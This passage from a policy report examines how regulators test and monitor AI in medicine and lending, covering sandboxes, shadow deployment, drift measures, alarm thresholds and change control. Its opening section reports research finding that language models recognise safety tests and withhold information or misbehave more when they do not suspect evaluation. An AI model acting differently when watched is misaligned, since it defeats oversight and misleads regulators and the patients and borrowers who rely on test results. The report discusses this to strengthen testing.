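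Developers have found that some models behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes said during safety tests that it was probably being tested. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with this recognition, the model misbehaved more often in some of the tests. OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research found that models were less likely to act covertly, for example by withholding information, when their reasoning mentioned that they were being evaluated. There is little reason to expect newer, more capable models to be worse at spotting a test.

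These experiments show that a regulator cannot assume behaviour under known observation will continue afterwards. They looked for deception and sabotage, so they don't show that a model would give better medical advice or fairer loan decisions under test. If a model recognised 80% of 30,000 clean cases as tests, only the other 6,000 would be good evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test, and the upper bound would be 1 in 2,000. The regulator would also struggle to identify those 6,000, since a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

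The problem mainly concerns language models. A conventional credit-scoring model won't behave differently in a test unless somebody builds it to, as Slack and colleagues did with discriminatory models whose bias LIME and SHAP failed to detect.

#### How far shadow deployment helps

A realistic shadow deployment removes most of the clues a model could use to detect a test. When TORTUS AI reran real consultations in the background, its software processed what doctors and patients had said, with no invented patients or artificial questions. If the input is identical to what the model would receive in ordinary use, nothing in it can reveal the test. Shadow deployment therefore works well against this problem for systems that produce one output from one input, such as a draft note, a reading of a scan or a credit decision.

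Shadow tests work less well for systems that hold conversations or take actions. A chatbot's questions affect what the patient says next, so a recording of somebody else's conversation soon stops matching what the chatbot asks. An agent that makes payments cannot send real money in a shadow test, so the company has to build a simulated payment system, and any oddity in it could be a clue to the agent that it is being tested. For these products, the company could run a small live trial with limits on the size of each payment, or compare results from obvious tests with results from live use. A much higher error rate in live use would be a reason to investigate, although harder cases could also explain it.

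Shadow deployment does nothing about the supplier's next update or about who marks the results.

### What an EU exit report is worth

After TEMPO or the Airlock, a company's results count at most as ordinary evidence for any authorisation or certificate it still needs. The EU's AI Act goes further by setting out how authorities should treat a sandbox result. Article 57 requires each member state to have at least one AI sandbox, its own or shared, running by 2 August 2027, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*. The Digital Omnibus postponed this deadline by a year. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the law appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026.

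The authority that runs the sandbox must give each participant an exit report on its activities, their results and what the parties learned. A participant can also request written proof of the activities it completed successfully, and may use both documents to help show that its system complies with the Act. Market surveillance authorities, which police products on sale, and notified bodies, which certify some products beforehand, must take both documents "positively into account". This is meant to speed up, "to a reasonable extent", the assessment of whether a system complies, but the article does not define that phrase.

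The European Commission adopted detailed rules for these sandboxes on 10 November 2026. According to their recitals, reproduced in Europalov's *KI-forordningen* (2026), leaving a sandbox does not mean that the system is approved for sale or presumed to comply with the Act. A firm can get that presumption by following the official European standards, most of which do not exist yet.

The European Commission's draft *Commission Implementing Regulation* (2025) required the written proof to list the types of activity completed, the legal requirements evaluated and whether the firm had finished the project. The exit report had to add the regulatory questions examined, how the parties resolved them, any serious incidents and lessons for similar cases. The draft did not expressly require an error rate or the number of cases tested, and without those two figures a notified body could not apply even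 the rule of three.

An exit report may carry the least weight in lending, where providers will do their own assessments without a notified body. It would matter mainly if a market surveillance authority later investigated the lender.

#### Whether it should count for more

Some scholars want a successful exit from a sandbox to create a presumption of conformity. Ahern cites a proposal by Novelli and colleagues for simpler and faster assessments based on the exit documents, which would save firms from proving the same thing twice. Without a benefit like this, well-advised companies may skip the sandbox and work directly from the standards. As a compromise, Luxembourg's sandbox will offer "an assurance of compliance", while notified bodies will still provide the formal certification.

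The duplication is a burden, particularly for a small company. But a presumption covering the whole system would rest partly on a short trial of a selected product, and would share that trial's limits. A narrower rule would be safer. A notified body could accept a sandbox authority's finding that a company's technical documentation is adequate, without repeating the work, but would still judge for itself how often the system fails.

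Extra weight would also make it more tempting for companies to shop around among sandboxes. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026) warns that uneven resources could lead companies to choose less stringent ones. The Act aims for every member state to recognise participation in the same way, so a report from a lenient authority could help a firm across the EU. The Commission's November rules set common criteria to reduce the differences. The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026) reports that member states have also agreed common principles for sandboxes in general.

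### Teaching the regulator

Defenders of sandboxes can reply that most of these criticisms miss the point, because a sandbox is meant to teach regulators, not to certify products. The AI Act lists "evidence-based regulatory learning" among the aims of its sandboxes. The Airlock's pilot aimed to investigate regulatory problems using real products, recommend changes to the rules, evaluate the sandbox itself and secure future funding, but not to find out whether any product was safe.

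On this view, it makes sense to choose unusual products. Under the EU's November rules, authorities are to consider how much they could learn from a project and how widely they could apply what they learn. So a product that fits the existing rules perfectly would be a poor choice, even if it were more typical of what patients and borrowers will use.

Small trials are also much better at finding problems than at ruling them out. If a fault affects 1% of cases, a trial of 300 independent cases has about a 95% chance of including at least one example. One example can show that a rule has a gap or that a safeguard doesn't work. Philips found the flaw in its machine grader with only 70 summaries.

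Ahern writes that Mark Walport, then the British government's chief scientific adviser, came up with the idea of a regulatory sandbox and based it on clinical trials of medicines. Sandboxes kept the close supervision and the limited exposure of the public, but generally not the control group or the sample size calculated in advance, both of which regulators require before they accept that a medicine works. Omitting them is reasonable if the purpose is learning, but it means a sandbox result cannot substitute for a clinical trial.

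The defence of sandboxes depends on regulators sharing what they learn. Ahern notes that sandboxes are expensive and help few firms directly, and that there is little research into whether they work. Spain plans to publish the technical guides its sandbox produces so that companies outside it can benefit.

### Participation presented as endorsement

A company gains from having worked with a regulator, whatever the regulator intends. Ahern cites critics of financial sandboxes who call this "risk-washing" and worry that participation creates a false impression of safety and compliance. Even a true statement can create that impression. Philips could truthfully describe AutoImpression as "tested in the MHRA's AI Airlock", although it ran out of time to assess whether the summaries were clinically accurate.

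Firms raised more money after entering the FCA's Regulatory Sandbox, so investors may also respond to participation. Investors may be right that these firms understand the rules better, but a patient or borrower is more likely to take the regulator's name as a sign that the product works.

Utah's agreement with Doctronic requires the state's written approval before the company mentions the agreement in advertising. The AI Act leaves more room for selective publicity, because an authority may publish a full exit report only if the company explicitly agrees. A company could therefore announce that it had completed a sandbox and keep an unflattering report private. Authorities could prevent this by allowing companies to advertise their participation only if the report is published. The report should include how many cases the company tested, how many failed and who did the counting.

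## Monitoring after release

A trial covers one version of a system for a few months, so regulators also want evidence from the years when people rely on it. Health regulators call collecting this evidence post-market monitoring, or surveillance, and British law requires every device maker to do it. The MHRA does not tell makers how to track specific risks such as drift, a change over time in a system's inputs or performance. Methods are also unsettled in the United States, where the FDA asked the public in September 2025 which measures, data sources and triggers for reassessment work in practice, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. Financial supervisors expect monitoring as part of model risk management.

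### What a firm can measure

The simplest check is to repeat the tests that the product passed before approval, as the FDA's August 2026 paper suggests. The Paragon Health Institute, an American think tank, recommends that makers of some devices periodically rerun these tests on the original data. A lower score would show that the product has changed. But because the test data stay the same, repeating the tests cannot reveal changes in the patients or equipment. If a hospital buys a new scanner, the software may misread the new images and still get the same score on the original data.

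Experts can instead review a sample of real outputs, which shows how the product handles current patients. This costs more, and sometimes the experts don't know the right answer. A genetic test can confirm the suggestions of Eye2Gene, a tool for inherited eye diseases that took part in the Airlock's second phase, but the result may take a long time and is often inconclusive. Innolitics reports that the FDA asks whether "machine-based supervisory agents" could do some of the monitoring. In the Airlock's work on Safe Summarisation, an NHS tool that uses a language model to summarise patients' notes, a language model acting as judge was not enough by itself.

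Drift detection needs no right answers, because it compares a system's current inputs or outputs with earlier ones. Lenders often use the population stability index:

PSI = Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ) × ln(aᵢ / eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the share of applicants in score band *i* when the lender built the model, and aᵢ is the share now. Suppose 20% of applicants had low scores, 50% middling scores and 30% high scores, and the shares are now 35%, 45% and 20%. The three terms are 0.084, 0.005 and 0.041, so the index is 0.13. By convention, lenders treat an index below 0.1 as stable and one above 0.25 as a large shift, so they would look more closely at 0.13. The model may still be right, because the new applicants may really be riskier.

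Complaints and outcomes are closer to what regulators care about, but a firm has to break them down by group. Suppose a bank's chatbot serves 100,000 customers and normally gets 200 complaints a month, four of them from the 2,000 customers aged over 80. After an update, customers over 80 make 16 complaints in a month. The bank's total rises only to 212, which looks like ordinary variation, but a rise from four to 16 in that group would almost never happen by chance.

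### Setting an alarm threshold

These measures all vary by chance, so the firm has to decide how large a change should prompt an investigation. Suppose a firm sells chest X-ray software to 100 hospitals, and the software gets 5% of readings wrong. Each month, experts check 200 readings from each hospital. They will find an average of ten errors at each hospital, but the number will vary from month to month. The firm wants to know quickly if the error rate at any hospital doubles to 10%.

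| Errors that trigger an investigation | False alarms a month if all 100 hospitals are normal | Chance of missing a doubled error rate in a given month |
|---|---|---|
| 13 or more | 20 | 3% |
| 15 or more | 8 | 9% |
| 17 or more | 2 | 21% |
| 20 or more | Fewer than 1 | 47% |

At a hospital that takes 5,000 X-rays a month, a doubled error rate adds 250 wrong readings for each month it goes unnoticed. A lower threshold would catch the problem sooner, but staff who investigate 20 false alarms a month may stop taking alarms seriously. The company can reduce both false alarms and missed problems only by checking more readings. With 400 readings per hospital and a threshold of 30 errors, the chance of a false alarm at each hospital falls to about 2% and the chance of a missed problem to about 4%.

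Participants in an MHRA workshop in March 2025 suggested investigating a deviation of, for example, 5% from an agreed standard. If that means five percentage points, the error rate in this example would double from 5% to 10%. If it means 5% of the usual error rate, the rate would rise only from 5% to 5.25%, and the company would need about 60,000 checked readings to detect the change reliably. Some participants proposed a lower threshold for closer monitoring and a higher one for intervention. In the example, the experts could check another 200 readings if they found 13 errors, and the hospital could restrict the software's use if they found 20.

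The MHRA wants thresholds to be clinically meaningful because a firm with enough data can detect changes that might not matter to any patient. A firm that checked a million readings, for example, could detect a rise from 5% to 5.1%.

### FAMOS in Leeds and Glasgow

During the Airlock's pilot, the company Newton's Tree tested FAMOS, a dashboard for monitoring hospitals' AI products in real time. It tracks a product's output values, the quality of its input data, and how often staff agree with it. A hospital can examine its own data in detail, while makers and regulators see only anonymised or combined trends.

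Newton's Tree used FAMOS to monitor chest X-ray software from two suppliers at hospitals in Leeds and Glasgow. The MHRA's report gives interim results, with 180 reports reviewed. The input measure revealed differences between the sites. Glasgow's X-rays had twice as many artefacts, such as jewellery, and fell into four clusters, probably because they came from four hospitals. A maker could use this to check whether its software does worse at one of the hospitals.

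Agreement between staff and the software rose over time in Glasgow but stayed fairly stable in Leeds. The report's summary calls this "a pattern of over-reliance", but its detailed account says only that the pattern may suggest a susceptibility to automation bias. Newton's Tree recruited four trainee radiologists in Glasgow, and some of their sessions were at night or early in the morning. In Leeds it recruited three radiographers with more than ten years' experience and one trainee, who worked from nine to five. The more cautious wording is better supported, because inexperience or tiredness could explain the difference between the sites, and a single reader could have produced much of the trend.

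Staff may agree with the software more often because they have learned when it is right, but FAMOS does not record whether anyone's answer was correct. To find out, the hospital could have experts re-read a sample of the X-rays, or it could plant errors among the software's outputs, a method researchers have used in experiments on human review.

The pilot also found no clear method for setting thresholds for the three measures. A hospital that saw agreement rise from 85% to 92% would have no established way to decide whether to retrain its staff, withdraw the software or do nothing. Workshop participants also noted that the dashboard did not include demographic data, which hospitals often record incompletely, so a problem affecting only one group of patients might go unnoticed.

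### When people stop checking

A later MHRA finding is that human oversight may weaken as people come to trust a product. This is based mostly on what workshop participants expected, because the Airlock did not measure how carefully people checked over time. Experiments on automation bias and on searching for rare objects make the finding plausible.

The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop* reports that participants in the February 2026 workshop proposed tracking how long clinicians spend reviewing each output and how much feedback they give. The MHRA's programme report adds to these measures how heavily clinicians edit the outputs. Software can record these signals automatically, so they are easy to collect, but they are ambiguous. If clinicians used to edit 12% of summaries and now edit 4%, the summaries may have improved or the clinicians may have stopped reading them.

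Having experts check a sample of the original drafts can help show whether clinicians are missing errors. If the experts find that 10% of the drafts needed a correction, clinicians who edited only 4% must have let at least 6% through uncorrected. A hospital should also not set a target for review time, because staff could meet it by leaving a summary open while they do something else.

Workshop participants attributed over-reliance to the product, the workload and the setting rather than to individual carelessness. They wanted manufacturers to design products that help people properly check the output. If a manufacturer counts human review as a safeguard, the MHRA recommends that it monitor whether the review still works and reassess it if it weakens, as it would any other safeguard.

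### Failures that nobody reports

Regulators also rely on people to tell them when something goes wrong. British device makers report incidents through an online system called MORE, and clinicians and patients can use the Yellow Card scheme. Under the new British rules, an erroneous result from a diagnostic device is a reportable incident. Taken literally, this rule would produce 5,000 reports if software misread 5% of 100,000 scans.

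The MHRA had received few reports about AI devices by March 2025. Workshop participants suggested that the products might be performing well, that people might not know what to report, or that monitoring might be too difficult. Some thought makers feared that a report would look like an admission of wrongdoing. Participants also heard anecdotes of AI errors in the NHS, so good performance is unlikely to fully explain the low number of reports.

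American reporting has similar gaps. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined adverse event reports for about 950 AI devices and concluded that the FDA's reporting system was inadequate for judging their safety. A failure of AI software can be harder to recognise than a broken infusion pump, which a nurse can see has stopped. If software misses a tumour and the radiologist agrees with it, the hospital may record only the radiologist's mistake.

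Recalls are easier to count, and Lee and colleagues (2025) found 182 of them, involving 60 of 950 AI devices. Errors in diagnosis or measurement were the most common cause. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, so close monitoring is especially valuable in that first year. But a device is recalled only if somebody notices a fault, so a device with no recalls may be safe or may have had little scrutiny.

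### Changes agreed in advance

Correcting a fault in a medical device may require a new review if the change is significant. A predetermined change control plan, like the one for UpDoc's insulin app, lets the maker make changes agreed at approval without a new review, provided each change passes the tests set in the plan. American plans appeared as early as 2020, several years before Congress authorised them, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

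The plan for Safe Summarisation uses the same measures to monitor the system and to decide whether a planned change can go ahead. The NHS team monitors the rate of hallucinations, how complete the summaries are and whether the patient's notes support them. If a new prompt makes summaries shorter but raises the hallucination rate above the limit, the team cannot make the change under the plan.

The status of such plans in Britain is still uncertain. The MHRA supports them in principle, but the regulations did not formally provide for them during the Airlock's second phase. A draft of the Medical Devices (Amendment) Regulations 2026, published while the MHRA was preparing its report, would introduce them for products that an Approved Body oversees, but not for Class I devices or general laboratory tests.

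It is also hard to decide what a plan should cover. Participants in the February workshop agreed that the technical size of a change is a poor guide to its importance. Moving a decimal point on a screen takes one line of code but could lead a doctor to misread a result. DeepX AI, which makes a tool for triaging suspected skin cancer, explored whether a plan could reduce in stages how many of the tool's outputs clinicians confirm. The model might not change, but patients would lose some of the protection that a clinician provides.

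Small changes can also add up. Suppose a plan allows any update that lowers sensitivity by no more than one percentage point. After five such updates, a tool that started at 92% could be at 87% without any update breaking the rule. The maker can prevent this by comparing each update with both the previous version and the version the regulator approved.

A plan should also explain how to return to an earlier version if an update goes wrong. Restoring the software is usually possible, but returning to work without AI may be much harder because a hospital may have changed its staffing and procedures around the product.

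### Updates chosen by the supplier

Change control is harder when another company supplies and can update the language model inside a product. The NHS's *Exploring the future of medical device regulation with the MHRA's AI Airlock* discusses whether a change control plan could cover replacing Claude 3.7 with Claude 4.6, for example. The Safe Summarisation plan covered changes of foundation model and treated them as major or minor depending partly on whether the new model belonged to the same family. Most workshop participants thought changing to a different version would usually fall outside a plan.

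The participants' caution is reasonable, because a new version can change every answer the product gives. But a ban on using plans to switch versions could leave makers on an old model with known faults while they wait for a review. A plan could allow the switch if the maker first repeats its full set of approval tests and runs the new version in the background on real cases.

This works only if the maker knows about the update beforehand. The FDA asks what contracts and technical controls could help makers detect changes by suppliers. Innolitics advises makers to negotiate advance notice and the right to stay on a fixed version, and has proposed rerunning tests every night. Nightly tests would catch some unannounced changes, but only after patients had used the new version for up to a day. They also need a suitable threshold for raising an alarm, because a language model's answers vary even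 when the model hasn't changed. A nightly test with a 1% false alarm rate would produce three or four false alarms a year.

### Less evidence before sale, more after it

In August 2026 the FDA raised the possibility of accepting more uncertainty about a generative AI device before sale in return for close monitoring afterwards, but it has not decided whether to do so. Lenz (2026) points out in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the idea is not entirely new. Earlier FDA guidance said that data collected after sale could sometimes settle remaining questions about effectiveness, but in Lenz's experience the agency has been reluctant to rely on this.

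#### The case for the trade

Innolitics argues that a premarket study tests one version of a device on one group of patients, months before launch. The maker must also pay for the study before the device earns anything, which can bankrupt a small company. Monitoring covers later versions and the people who use the device, and can catch failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics has a commercial interest in the outcome, but some of its argument is hard to dispute.

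Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice to one patient in 1,000. A study of 300 patients would have about a 74% chance of including no such case. If 200,000 patients used the chatbot in its first year, there would be about 200 cases to find.

#### The case against it

In each of those 200 cases, a patient received dangerous advice. Trial participants have agreed to take part and usually get extra supervision, whereas customers may assume the FDA has already established that the product is safe. Monitoring might also miss most of the cases. If users reported one in 20, the FDA would receive ten reports and have to work out whether they had a common cause.

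Monitoring also depends on cooperation that is often missing. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA is asking how makers, clinicians, hospitals and others should share the work. At the Airlock's 2025 workshop, makers and hospitals each complained that the other was hard to engage once a product was in use. Coleman's *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (2025) notes that Robert Califf, a former FDA commissioner, has said the agency cannot by itself oversee AI after sale.

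The FDA can already order some device makers to collect data after sale, but Lenz thinks the new ideas for monitoring may need further legal powers. Acting on the data is also harder than getting it. In 2011 the FDA approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, on condition that a further trial confirm its benefit. In 2019 the trial found no benefit, but the FDA did not withdraw the approval until 2023. Software is easier to switch off than a drug is to remove from pharmacies, but a company could still contest a withdrawal, and hospitals that depended on the product might side with the company.

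Innolitics also says any serious manufacturer will monitor its product anyway. If so, the FDA could ask for the monitoring data without requiring less premarket evidence in return.

#### Terms that would make the trade safer

The trade is easiest to defend for products whose mistakes do limited harm and soon become obvious. It is much harder to defend for a chatbot that decides whether chest pain needs an ambulance, because a patient wrongly told to stay home may die before anyone reviews the conversation.

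Even for lower-risk products, the FDA should set the conditions of sale before they go on the market. It could limit the number of patients at first, have independent clinicians review a fixed sample of outputs, and set the error rate at which sales must stop. The authorisation could also expire after a year unless the maker produced the agreed evidence that its product worked, so the FDA could remove the product without having to prove that it was dangerous.
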